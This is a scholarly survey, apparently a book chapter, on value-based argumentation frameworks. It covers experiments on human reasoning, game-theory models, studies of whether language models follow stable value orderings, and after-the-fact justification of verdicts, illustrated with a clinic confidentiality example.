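| Values only | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |
| Same answer for everyone | 75% ({A, C}) | 73.5% ({A, C}) | 59% ({A}) |

In the first experiment, the confidence intervals for the VAF (65.3 to 73.9) and the values-only model (69.1 to 74.6) mostly overlap. In the second, the VAF did better than the values-only model, but the VAF's figure covers only the 45 students who gave each argument at most one value. Bodanza and Freidin suspect that they weakened the values-only model by asking for separate ratings instead of a direct comparison. Older psychological experiments had found that people can give one option a higher numerical rating but choose the other.

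Adding values to the attack graph improved its predictions by only three points in the first experiment and one in the second. This may be partly due to the wording of the question. Students reported which arguments *defeat* others, not which ones attack others, so a student who said that A defeats B may already have weighed life against property. The "plain" graph would then already include her values, so we cannot conclude from its score that values make no difference.

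The last row gives the result of predicting that every student would accept A and C, without reading their other answers. This guess beats all the models in the first two experiments, even though the models use students' stated values and defeats. The guess has the benefit of hindsight, and its success rate covers all the students, whereas the VAF's does not. But {A, C} is also Coleman's original view, so a modeller could have proposed it in advance.

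### Accepting an objection that fails

In a VAF, an audience may accept both arguments when an attack fails, as Katie does with the plane and the train. The third experiment tested this rule, the one that most clearly separates a VAF from other treatments of preferences. Bodanza and Freidin suspected that people still see a conflict and reject the attacking argument. They gave 56 students a paper questionnaire with two arguments. A is that the evidence proves X guilty, so the court should convict him. B is that this evidence was obtained illegally, so the court cannot convict him on it.

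Most students read the dispute as intended. Seventy percent thought B attacks A, and only 18 percent thought A attacks B. Most also linked A to the value of evidence (84 percent) and B to the legality of the process (71 percent). Nothing attacks B, so it is accepted in a VAF under every ordering of the values. Someone who ranks evidence above legality should accept both arguments, and anyone else should accept B alone.

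Forty-five percent of students chose only A, 27 percent only B and 14 percent both, so about four in ten accepted B, the argument accepted under every value ordering. Among students who agreed with the intended labels and ranked evidence first, eight chose A alone and one chose both. Of those who ranked the two values equally, nine chose A alone and five chose B alone, although the VAF predicts B for all of them.

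Bodanza and Freidin report that their own hypothesis matched the answers of 85 percent of the 27 relevant students, and the VAF matched 22 percent. These figures aren't comparable, because the first counts as a success anyone who accepted at most one argument, while the second requires a particular answer. The split of eight students to one is better evidence, though the sample is very small. Bodanza and Freidin suggest modelling the persisting conflict as a reversed attack, so that A defeats B when evidence ranks higher.

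The VAF can be defended in two ways. The questionnaire asked which argument the students would accept "as the winner", and a person can accept an objection without thinking it wins. Someone who ranks evidence first accepts B, but the only attack B makes fails, so B is not *effective* and A is the only effective argument. If "winner" means an argument to act on, the eight students' answers agree with the theory.

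B is also a bad example of an objection that one can accept and override. Katie can agree that the plane is quicker without settling what she should do. But B's conclusion is that the evidence cannot be used to convict X, and anyone who accepts that has rejected A. A student could accept that the police broke the law and still want a conviction, but she could not express that view by accepting B. This reply is less favourable to the framework, because a VAF cannot distinguish an objection that states a drawback from one that forbids the action.

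### The same trial in two versions

In the fourth experiment, 74 students from two universities judged two versions of a dispute about a trial. In one version, argument A is that X should be acquitted because a first piece of evidence shows that he was not responsible. Argument B is that a second piece, together with the first, clearly shows that he was responsible. Argument C is that the second piece was obtained illegally, so nobody can use it to convict him. The other version swaps guilt and innocence. In both versions, C attacks B and B attacks A.

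The VAF accepts C under every ordering, along with B for students who rank evidence above legality and A for everyone else. No student chose exactly the predicted pair. This is weaker evidence against the VAF than it seems, because the acceptance rates for the three arguments add up to only slightly more than 100 percent, so nearly everyone chose a single argument. But even if students had to pick one, 66 percent of those who put evidence first left out C, the argument the VAF always accepts.

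When Bodanza and Freidin counted any choice from the predicted pair as a success, the VAF succeeded about 35 percent of the time. The values-only model succeeded about 77 percent of the time among students who saw the acquittal version first and 64 percent among those who saw it second. The 35 percent figure is puzzling because a student who picked one of the three arguments at random would choose from the predicted pair two times out of three.

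The researchers had also expected the framing to affect the answers, because mock jurors tend to be lenient. About a fifth of the students ranked the two values differently in the two versions. Most of these students moved between a tie and a preference, and the changes slightly favoured the accused. The differences in which arguments the students accepted were not statistically significant. Just under 60 percent chose the argument in the same position both times.

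Across the four experiments, Bodanza and Freidin conclude that people seldom accept an argument regardless of how they rank the values, and that they tend to accept arguments that promote values they hold. The second conclusion has more support than the first. The students all came from one city and judged only two kinds of story. Hardly anyone in the first experiment ranked property above life, so the insulin case did not test whether people with opposite rankings reach the same conclusion.

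### Which graph people have in mind

Similar trouble arises in experiments that don't involve values. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated a 2010 study by Rahwan and colleagues with many more people. In one example, the first argument is that the power is out, so Claire cannot charge her phone. The objection is that the TV is playing, so the power is not out. The reply is that the TV is broken, so it is not playing. In Dung's framework, the reply fully restores the first argument. Averaged over all the examples, participants rated the first argument's conclusion 5.61 out of 7 when they had seen only that argument, and 5.21 after they had also seen the objection and the reply. As in the original study, the first arguments recovered, but not completely.

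Showing all three arguments at once gave a similar average (5.12). Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think participants may have had a different graph in mind. "The TV is playing" and "the TV is broken, so it is not playing" contradict each other, so someone could read each as attacking the other. Dung's theory then no longer selects the first argument, and a lower rating is reasonable.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) asked people how the statements in a dialogue were related, and found that their answers often differed from what the researchers intended. Participants also relied on personal knowledge that they did not necessarily disclose, and saw some statements as supporting others, a relation that neither Dung's frameworks nor VAFs contain.

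If people differ from the model partly because they have another graph in mind, showing them the graph should bring their judgments closer to the model's. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested this with master's students in Belgrade. All the students rated the strength of short arguments, and one group also saw a diagram of the attacks. One principle the researchers tested is that two disputes with the same pattern of attacks should get the same ratings, whatever they are about. Across five pairs of disputes, 7 to 49 percent of the students without diagrams followed this principle, compared with 49 to 74 percent of those with them.

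A VAF relies on a similar principle, since its verdict depends only on the attacks, the labels and the ordering. The improvement suggests that some of Bodanza and Freidin's students might have come closer to the VAF's verdict if they had seen Martina's graph. It does not show that the diagram's verdict was right, and students who see arrows may simply infer what answer the researchers want.

### Explaining how people divide money

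Bench-Capon's group has also used value orderings to explain other people's experiments, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a small sum with another, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep everything, but about 70 percent of players give something away, typically around a quarter of the sum.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008), in *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, model the dictator's choice with five possible splits of 100 and five values: the dictator's own money, the other player's money, the pleasure of giving, looking generous, and equality. More money is always better, so an argument for a split based on money can be met with the objection that another split would provide more. However, they assume that any gift provides the pleasure of giving and that a larger gift adds no more of it. To choose a given split, the dictator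 must then rank the values in a certain order.

- *Keep everything.* The dictator ranks her own money above all four other values.
- *Keep 70 and give 30.* She ranks giving or looking generous above her own money, and her own money above equality and the other player's money.
- *Split equally.* She ranks equality above giving and above both players' money.
- *Give everything away.* She ranks the other player's money above her own and above equality.

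Almost everyone in the experiments makes one of the first three choices. The model may also explain why the framing of the game matters. If the other player starts with all the money and the dictator may take some, nothing she does counts as giving, so that argument disappears. Taking 30 makes the split more equal, so equality now supports taking. The same ordering of values can therefore lead to less generous behaviour, as the economist Nicholas Bardsley found when he let players take their partner's money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that the framing may also change the ordering, for example by making the starting position look unfair.

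As Bodanza and Freidin note, later work with Peter McBurney also applied this approach to the ultimatum game. In that game, the second player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so the first player has to consider what the second player will accept. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that value-based models had needed assumptions about other people's beliefs and preferences, and they propose a method that uses only the reasoner's own.

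These models start from a choice and work back to an ordering of values that would justify it. Nobody asked the dictators how they ranked equality and money, so the orderings explain their choices but don't predict them. Bodanza and Freidin asked people for their ranking and checked whether their choices followed from it, which is a much harder test to pass. The wild animal cases showed the same gap between fitting old decisions and predicting new ones.

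An economist could object that the arguments are unnecessary because a formula giving each value a weight would explain the same behaviour. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that a formula applied only to the final amounts would recommend the same split however the game began, so it would have to take account of how the players got there. They also think people are bad at giving their interests numerical weights. The Martina results slightly support this, since Bodanza and Freidin's values-only model did worse with ratings from 1 to 10 than with direct comparisons. But in the first experiment that model did as well as the VAF without using any attacks, which supports the economist's objection.

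### Whether people's judgments count against the model

Bodanza and Freidin do not think their results invalidate VAFs as an account of how people *should* reason. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues defend the general point by comparison with probability theory, which nobody thinks should change because people are very poor at reasoning about probability. They do accept that a theory of good reasoning should use concepts natural enough for people to follow it. VAFs only partly meet this requirement. The students had no trouble saying what B promotes, but 73 percent gave no value for D in the first experiment.

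The comparison with probability overstates the support for VAFs in one respect. The rules of probability have support that does not depend on anyone's intuitions, because a person who breaks them can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The VAF rule that a failed attack leaves both arguments standing has no such support. It is one of several possible rules, and it appeals largely because it seems natural to say "even though y, I will accept x". If most people do not reason that way, the rule is less justified.

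The experiments bear less on other parts of the framework. The theorem that a complete ordering of values gives one position is a mathematical result, and the demand that a person treat every clash between the same two values alike does not depend on how many people meet it. If Martina's critic ranks property above life in this case and life above property in the next, we can ask the critic for a reason, even if most people do the same.

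The experiments bear directly on persuasion, because persuasion is a psychological matter. Bench-Capon's game treats a claim that survives every ordering of the values as one that a challenger has to accept, but most of the students in the third experiment rejected such a claim. Anyone trying to persuade real people should therefore not rely on a claim having that status. Bodanza and Freidin advise finding an argument that promotes a value the listener already prefers.

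## Language models in value dilemmas: whether they follow a stable ordering

Bodanza and Freidin could ask each student for only one ranking and a few judgments. Researchers can give a language model thousands of dilemmas and infer a ranking from its choices, much as others inferred one from the decisions in the wild animal cases. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and they usually report a list of values from most to least favoured. To count as an audience's ordering, such a list also has to predict the model's choices in new dilemmas. Those choices should not change when somebody rewords the question or swaps the two options.

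### From choices to a ranking

Researchers choose a set of values, write dilemmas with two options each, and label every option with the values it serves. One dilemma in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) is whether Emma should make her health status public. Doing so serves honesty and courage, and keeping quiet serves privacy and independence. If each option serves only one value, the dilemma has the structure of the tax debate, and the model's choice indicates which value ranks higher.

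A rating formula then turns the choices into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each value a strength and assumes that a value with strength *s* beats one with strength *t* in a fraction *s*/(*s* + *t*) of dilemmas. Suppose two models each face 30 dilemmas for each pair among three values.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty against care | honesty wins 20 | honesty wins 24 |
| Care against privacy | care wins 20 | care wins 20 |
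| Honesty against privacy | honesty wins 24 | privacy wins 18 |
| Total wins for honesty, care, privacy | 44, 30, 16 | 36, 26, 28 |
| Fitted ranking | honesty, care, privacy | honesty, privacy, care |

Strengths of 4 for honesty, 2 for care and 1 for privacy fit Model X exactly. With these strengths, honesty should beat care in 4/6 of the dilemmas between the two and privacy in 4/5, and care should beat privacy in 2/3.

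The Elo formula, which comes from chess, uses a similar curve but updates the ratings after every choice. If two values start with 1,000 points and a win can earn at most 32, the first winner gains 16 points. If the other value wins next, it gains about 17 because it had the lower rating. It is now slightly ahead, although each value has won once. This effect of the order of wins matters little over thousands of dilemmas.

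Both formulas produce a ranking whatever the choices are. Model Y's fitted ranking is wrong about two of the three pairs, because the model usually picked privacy over honesty and care over privacy. It also usually picked honesty over care, so its choices are *intransitive* (they form a cycle), and no single ordering gives all three results. A published ranking therefore doesn't show that an ordering exists, and we have to check the choices behind it.

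### What the rankings look like

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They took 16 values from principles published by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, turned short questions about AI risk into detailed dilemmas and labelled the values behind each option. The researchers put 3,000 of these dilemmas to more than 20 models.

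All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, but they differed widely on care. Care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI system is told to grade only the technique of a student's creative writing, but the essay contains a coded cry for help about the student's home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it to a human, and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

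Such differences may partly reflect gaps in the rules that companies give their models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve models to favour one value over another. The models broke their companies' rules 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. The researchers attribute this to rules that contradict each other or are too vague to settle the case.

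*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between the options.

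All three models favoured connection least and growth over security, but growth and achievement were too close to separate, so the data support a partial ordering at most. Each value's score was its average win rate against the other three, which can hide a cycle just as a fitted ranking can. The dilemmas are more realistic than invented ones, but the way people describe their options may have affected the result. Someone who asks strangers whether to leave a small town may already be leaning towards leaving. Without knowing what human advisers would have chosen, we can't tell how much of the preference for growth comes from the models.

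Win rates also varied by topic, with security winning more often and growth less often in the women's advice forum than in the career forum. The broad ranking of values held. Because the forums contain different dilemmas, the win rates could differ even if a model weighed the same conflict the same way in both.

### Changing the format, the wording or the topic

Nair and Wang tested whether a model's ranking of values stays the same when the length of its answers changes. They used five small models, each before and after training to follow human preferences. For short answers, the models chose an option in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, whose options were labeled with values from a list of 301. They used TrueSkill, a rating method for team games, to divide the credit for each choice among the values that supported it.

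For long answers, the researchers asked each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its preferred values. A value scored higher the earlier it appeared. The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Among the long answers, the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the ranking from 5. Preference training improved consistency modestly.

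Part of this inconsistency is noise. When the researchers generated ten long answers to the same prompts with some randomness, the rankings for one model, OLMo, agreed poorly with each other. OLMo was also one of the models whose short and long answers matched worst. The methods also measure different things. One measures which values supported the chosen option, and the other which values the arguments mentioned first. These may differ because a writer may well begin with a consideration that she later rejects.

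They also report that the models' rankings were less stable on public issues such as crime and technology than on everyday dilemmas. But only 63 questions covered public issues, which is very little evidence for ranking 301 values, so the topic may not be the cause.

Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, in five different wordings. They also compared the rankings implied by the models' choices in dilemmas from five settings, such as healthcare. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude scored 0.55 across the wordings and 0.76 across the settings, while GPT-4o scored 0.63 and 0.69. Chiu and colleagues conclude that choices are a more reliable guide than self-reports. However, their method favours choices, because a ranking averaged over many dilemmas will be steadier than one based on a few direct questions.

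Letting three models reason longer before answering changed their value rankings little. Changing who was affected had a larger effect. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when a human was affected than when another AI system was, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower.

### What models state and what they choose

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Chiu and colleagues found a large gap between models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Between the stated and revealed rankings, it was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it came first in their choices.

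Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the model may give. They repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of naming a value. When asked about values in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48 percent of the time, and some always did.

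The researchers then left the neutral answers out of the rankings. When they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions but still forced a choice in the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because the dilemmas produced too few clear choices to determine a ranking.

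A model can therefore look inconsistent because the researchers required it to rank values it has no ranking for. An audience in a VAF can also have an incomplete ordering. The neutral answer "equal preference" leaves both attacks standing, whereas "depends" suggests that further facts would settle the choice. By discarding both answers, the researchers lose the evidence that could distinguish an incomplete ordering from one that varies with the case.

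### Testing for a single ordering

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, checked whether models had an ordering before trying to fit one. They used seven moral principles from psychology: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions of violations and asked which was morally worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each pair appeared at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gives 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total.

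A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so they read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first thing in the answer instead of collecting repeated answers. They then tested each set against three definitions of transitive choice.

| Definition | What the probabilities must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering, with errors | at least 1/2 for the higher-ranked option in every pair | 36 of 60 |
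| One ordering, firmly applied | at least 9/10 in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of orderings | the result of drawing an ordering at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of orderings is a natural idea for a system trained on the writing of many people, who would count as many audiences. Suppose a model uses the orderings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* equally often. It picks *x* over *y* two times in three, *y* over *z* two times in three, and *z* over *x* two times in three. Its majority choices form a cycle although each choice follows a consistent ordering, as can happen when a group votes. So a cycle in the totals rules out a single fixed ordering but not a mixture of several. For three values, a mixture requires that P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) be at most 1 however we assign the letters. With seven values, the probabilities must meet further conditions.

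GPT-5.2 came closest to having an ordering, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the first in 9 and the second in none, so its choices often leaned in consistent directions, but not strongly. These results are far from random, since a model that tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets.

However, a model can produce a consistent ranking without ranking values. A model that always chose the situation listed first would produce one if the pairs were listed in a consistent sequence, but its ranking would reverse when the situations swapped places. Something close to this happened with Grok 4.1 at the fourth level of severity. The two rankings that Wasson and colleagues report for it differ on 18 of the 21 pairs. In those pairs, the model favoured the same option number both times, even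 though that number referred to a different situation each time.

Across all five models, swapping the situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. This result is closer than it looks to Chen and colleagues' finding that 92.5 percent of choices stayed the same after a swap. If each of 21 choices has a 7.5 percent chance of changing, independently of the rest, all 21 stay the same only about 19 percent of the time, so about four in five rankings would change. A model can therefore keep most of its choices and still give a different full ranking. Grok's reversal is far too large to explain this way.

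*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tests nine models on 3,302 dilemmas that each escalate over five steps. It reports a non-transitive pattern of preferences, but its figures for DeepSeek-V3 do not show one. The model chose care over sanctity 59 percent of the time, sanctity over fairness 57 percent, and care over fairness 52 percent. These figures fit the ordering care, sanctity, fairness, and would form a cycle only if the model had chosen fairness over care more often than not. The preference for care over fairness is weaker than the other two would lead us to expect, but that does not change the order.

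### Three explanations for unstable choices

A model's ranking of values may change because it has no ordering, because its ordering depends on the context, or because the test measures a stable ordering badly. These explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Test | No ordering | Ordering depends on context | Measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | choices may be steady or not | choices are steady | choices vary around a steady majority |
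| Swap the options or reword the question | choices often change | choices stay the same | a few choices change, in no particular direction |
| Change one morally relevant fact | no pattern across stories | choices shift the same way in many stories | no shift beyond the usual variation |
| Predict choices in new dilemmas | the ranking does little better than guessing | the ranking predicts well only in similar situations | predictions improve as the data grow |

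Moral particularists would expect the pattern in the middle column, and it would not be a fault in a model or a person. But the change has to depend on something morally relevant, unlike the position of an option.

Random sampling cannot explain the failures in Wasson and colleagues' data, because the same prompt always gave the same probabilities. Wrong labels cannot explain them either, since the test checks only whether the 21 choices fit together, whatever value each description represents. A fixed bias towards one position could still hide a real ordering. Averaging the two presentations at each level of severity would cancel such a bias without mixing different situations, and testing those averages would be more informative than testing either presentation alone.

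When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the tests for one ordering with errors and for a mixture of orderings, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. They call this apparent shared hierarchy an artefact of averaging. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not passed the mixture test in any single set, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from single sets.

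That may be too strong, because averaging also removes noise, and with seven principles a single reversed pair makes two rankings differ. An average can fairly describe a model's tendencies, but it can't serve as an audience's ordering, which has to give the right result in each case. The average may also reflect the severity of the violations rather than a ranking of values. Human raters judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty at every level, so a model that always chose the more severe violation would put care above loyalty without ranking the two values.

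Evidence that context affects how language models rank values comes from Chiu and colleagues' comparison of humans and AI systems and from Wu and colleagues' study of escalating dilemmas. In the escalating dilemmas, Llama 3 70B chose loyalty over sanctity 22 percent of the time at the first step and 59 percent at the last. But the situation also changed at each step, and the model saw its earlier choices, so the shift may not be due to higher stakes alone. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers would need pairs of dilemmas that differ only in the stakes, with several wordings of each.

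The tests that used first-word probabilities also required models to answer without reasoning first. Chiu and colleagues found that extra reasoning hardly changed the average rankings, but this does not show whether it would make single choices more consistent.

### Giving a model an ordering

Developers can supply an ordering instead of looking for the model's own. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) added the instruction "always value A over B" to the prompt, so that each dilemma had one correct resolution. Their 12,000 dilemmas set honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, or autonomy against honesty. Without any instruction, GPT-5-mini chose honesty over justice in 57 percent of the English dilemmas, justice over autonomy in 70 percent and honesty over autonomy in 70 percent. These choices fit the ordering honesty, justice, autonomy, though the model applied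 it weakly. The next table gives the share of dilemmas that the model resolved as instructed.

| Instruction | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty above justice | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Justice above honesty | 72.8% | 57.0% |
| Justice above autonomy | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Autonomy above justice | 99.2% | 88.2% |
| Autonomy above honesty | 98.0% | 75.0% |
| Honesty above autonomy | 95.0% | 90.2% |

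Agarwal and Choudhury call prompting brittle and say that it cannot overturn entrenched biases, but the table supports a narrower conclusion, that prompting works unevenly across values and languages. In Hindi, the instruction to put honesty above justice lowered the share of honest choices from 64.5 percent to 61.8 percent. In English, the results for the other two pairs are close to perfect, even when the instructions reverse the model's usual preference.

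Some of the errors may come from the labels. In the printed example, a teenager must decide whether to tell her parents that her younger sibling lies about homework. Keeping the secret is labeled as respect for autonomy, although the story describes it as a wish to be fair. A second model checked the data and proposed edits to 4,055 of the 12,000 dilemmas, and the researchers used the edited version.

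Prompting a model to follow a ranking of values seems to work less well as the ranking gets longer. Mahajan and colleagues cite results from ConflictScope, a test by Andy Liu and colleagues that generates conflicts between chosen values. Including a ranking in the prompt improved a model's alignment with that ranking by about 23 percent for three values but only 4 percent for six. When Mahajan and colleagues prompted each model with its own stated ranking of 16 values, the models' choices often matched their rankings less well, and the Claude models consistently got worse.

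*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that ConflictScope's measure of steering handles such backward movements badly, so averages that include them can mislead. Following a long ranking is also harder than it seems, because an option may serve several values and the ranking alone does not determine how to weigh them together.

A model can bring up a value more often without ranking it higher. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) told a 13-billion-parameter model to align its replies with a named value. A score for how well the replies expressed that value rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Since the prompt named one value at a time, the result does not show what the model would do when two values conflict.

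Agarwal and Choudhury got more reliable results by training two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which had mostly picked the first option. They trained a separate copy for each pair of values on 3,200 dilemmas in which the correct option always followed the same preference. The copies then resolved more than 98 percent of unseen dilemmas correctly, even though the prompt didn't state the preference. They also resolved more than 90 percent of human-written dilemmas correctly. That estimate is rough because there were only 20 of these dilemmas for each pair, but it makes it less likely that the models had merely learned the style of the generated stories.

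The researchers could also reverse a trained preference without retraining. They subtracted a model's original parameters from its trained ones to find the changes made by training. Reversing all the changes produced nonsense, because the model had also learned how to answer in the required form. So they estimated the general part of the changes by averaging those of two models with opposite preferences, removed it, and reversed only the remainder. For the larger model, the reversed versions kept at least 98 percent of the accuracy of full training on two of the pairs, and on the third they fell to 85 percent only in Hindi.

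These models each have a stable preference between two values, but not a full ordering of values. The three main preferences were honesty over justice, justice over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty. These form a cycle, so no single audience could hold all three. The cycle causes no problem while each copy handles only one pair, but one model trained on all three would have no ordering to follow.

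Agarwal and Choudhury also combined the changes for two preferences to see whether this produced the third that transitivity implies. A model that ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should favour honesty over autonomy without further training. The combined models did little better than chance, but this may be due to how the changes were combined, since the two sets were almost unrelated. A more direct test would train one model on the first two preferences and then give it dilemmas about the third.

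### Language models and argumentation graphs

A VAF would not need the language model to have a value ordering. The model could write the arguments and mark the attacks, and a separate program could work out which arguments a given audience would accept. Two recent projects divide the work this way, but their graphs have no value orderings.

Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) describe a system in *ArgLLM-App* in which a language model builds a graph of arguments for and against a yes-or-no claim. Arguments in the graph can support as well as attack each other. Each has a numerical strength, and a fixed formula combines the strengths into a verdict. Users can see which arguments produced the verdict, and if they change the graph, the program revises its answer. Earlier tests of the method used claim verification, where it was competitive with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out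 its reasoning step by step.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several ways of building and using such graphs, both for decisions reached through debate and for checking facts against retrieved documents. In the debates, a method with numerical strengths did best among the argumentation methods. In fact-checking, a method without them improved on the baselines. So a formal graph can help a language model, but the best kind depends on the task.

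Neither test required a decision between values that people rank differently. Giving each argument a single strength suits a question such as whether a claim is true, since everyone should want the same answer. It would not represent Trevor and Katie, who need different verdicts from the same graph. No published system seems to have a language model label its arguments with values and a program evaluate them for different audiences.

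Researchers could test such a system by keeping the graph fixed and changing only the ordering. The program would apply the ordering exactly, whatever the language or the position of the options, so any remaining errors would come from the arguments, attacks and labels the model supplied. Those are hard to get right, as the homework example shows. If the model labels the sibling's secret as fairness one time and autonomy the next, the program will apply the same ordering to two different graphs and may return different verdicts.

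## Stating the ordering before the verdict: a guard against after-the-fact justification

A program that works out which arguments are acceptable under a given value ordering could also check a moral argument that an AI system has already made. The system would state how it ranks the values in the dispute, and a reviewer would ask whether its conclusion follows from that ranking. The reviewer would not have to share the ranking, because people who disagree about whether safety matters more than privacy can still agree on what follows from putting safety first.

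Bench-Capon wrote in 2003 that a judge's preference for one argument over another should be rational, "or at least capable of rationalization". A system that may choose its ranking of values after reaching its verdict can almost always meet the weaker of these conditions, which is a serious weakness in the proposal.

### An ordering for almost any verdict

Let x be an argument that promotes a value v in a framework without single-valued cycles. If EXTEND accepts x when applied only to the arguments that promote v and the attacks among them, then x is accepted in the whole framework under at least one ordering of the values.

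EXTEND accepts x under any ordering that ranks v first. Every attack on a v argument from outside the group then fails, as in the one-value test for objective acceptability, so EXTEND treats the v arguments exactly as it does within the group, where it accepts x.

An argument meets the condition if no argument with the same value attacks it. So if every argument has its own value, each one is accepted under some ordering. With *m* values, 1/*m* of the complete orderings put *v* first, so *x* is accepted under at least that share of them. An argument that fails the condition can still be accepted under some orderings, as A is under the property-first ordering in the six-argument insulin graph.

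### The patient's infection

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system for advice. A patient has a sexually transmitted infection and refuses to tell his partner.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| T: tell the partner, who could catch the infection | safety | K |
| K: keep the patient's confidence | privacy | T |
| W: if the clinic tells partners, patients will stop coming for tests | trust | T |

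If safety ranks first, the attacks of K and W on T both fail, so the audience accepts T and rejects K. If privacy ranks first, K defeats T. If trust ranks first, W defeats T, so nothing defeats K. The audience therefore accepts T under two of the six orderings, the minimum that the proof guarantees for three values, and K under four. The system can name an ordering that supports whichever answer it gives.

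The modeller has just as much freedom in assigning values and adding arguments. Patients who avoid tests will infect other people, so W could reasonably count as a safety argument. Its attack on T then succeeds under every ordering, and T becomes indefensible. Someone who favours telling the partner could instead add a reply to W, also based on trust, that the clinic explains its rule before testing anyone, so no patient will feel betrayed.

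| Modeller's choice | Orderings that accept T | Orderings that accept K |
|---|---|---|
| W promotes trust | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| W promotes safety | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| W promotes privacy | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Leave W out | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| W promotes trust, and a trust argument answers it | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

People can make any of these choices in good faith. *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* (Zurek and Wyner, 2022) models people who build their arguments only from claims that fit their values. Its example is a shopper who justifies buying a camera by the features that matter to her. Similarly, someone who cares little about trust in clinics may never think of W, so she can put safety first without noticing that she has left anything out.

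### When one framework can explain several people

Checking more than the verdict can limit this freedom. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, consider several people who each report which arguments defeat which others. They call these reports *rationalisable* if a single graph of attacks and a single set of value labels could have produced all of them, with only the value orderings differing between people.

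If nothing is fixed in advance, some attack graph and set of preferences will always fit the defeats one person reports. We can treat those defeats as the whole attack graph and say that she has no preferences, so every attack succeeds.

Fixing the attack graph makes the test much stricter. Every attack she leaves out must have failed, so she must rank the target's value above the attacker's. Airiau and colleagues prove that some ordering and labels explain her report if and only if it meets three conditions.

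- She reports no attack that the shared graph lacks.
- The attacks she leaves out do not form a ring, since each value in the ring would have to outrank the one before it.
- If a chain of omitted attacks leads from one argument to another, she does not report a direct attack from the start of the chain to its end. The chain already commits her to ranking the last value above the first, so the direct attack would fail too.

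In the infection graph, someone who says that neither T nor K defeats the other breaks the second condition, because she would have to rank safety and privacy each above the other. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating platform could detect this and ask her whether she thinks the two arguments conflict at all. A failed test can therefore help locate disagreements that are not about how values rank.

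If the labels are also fixed, she cannot ignore an attack between arguments with the same value, and the conditions apply to values instead of single arguments. If W is labelled as safety, for example, no ordering could explain why she ignores its attack on T.

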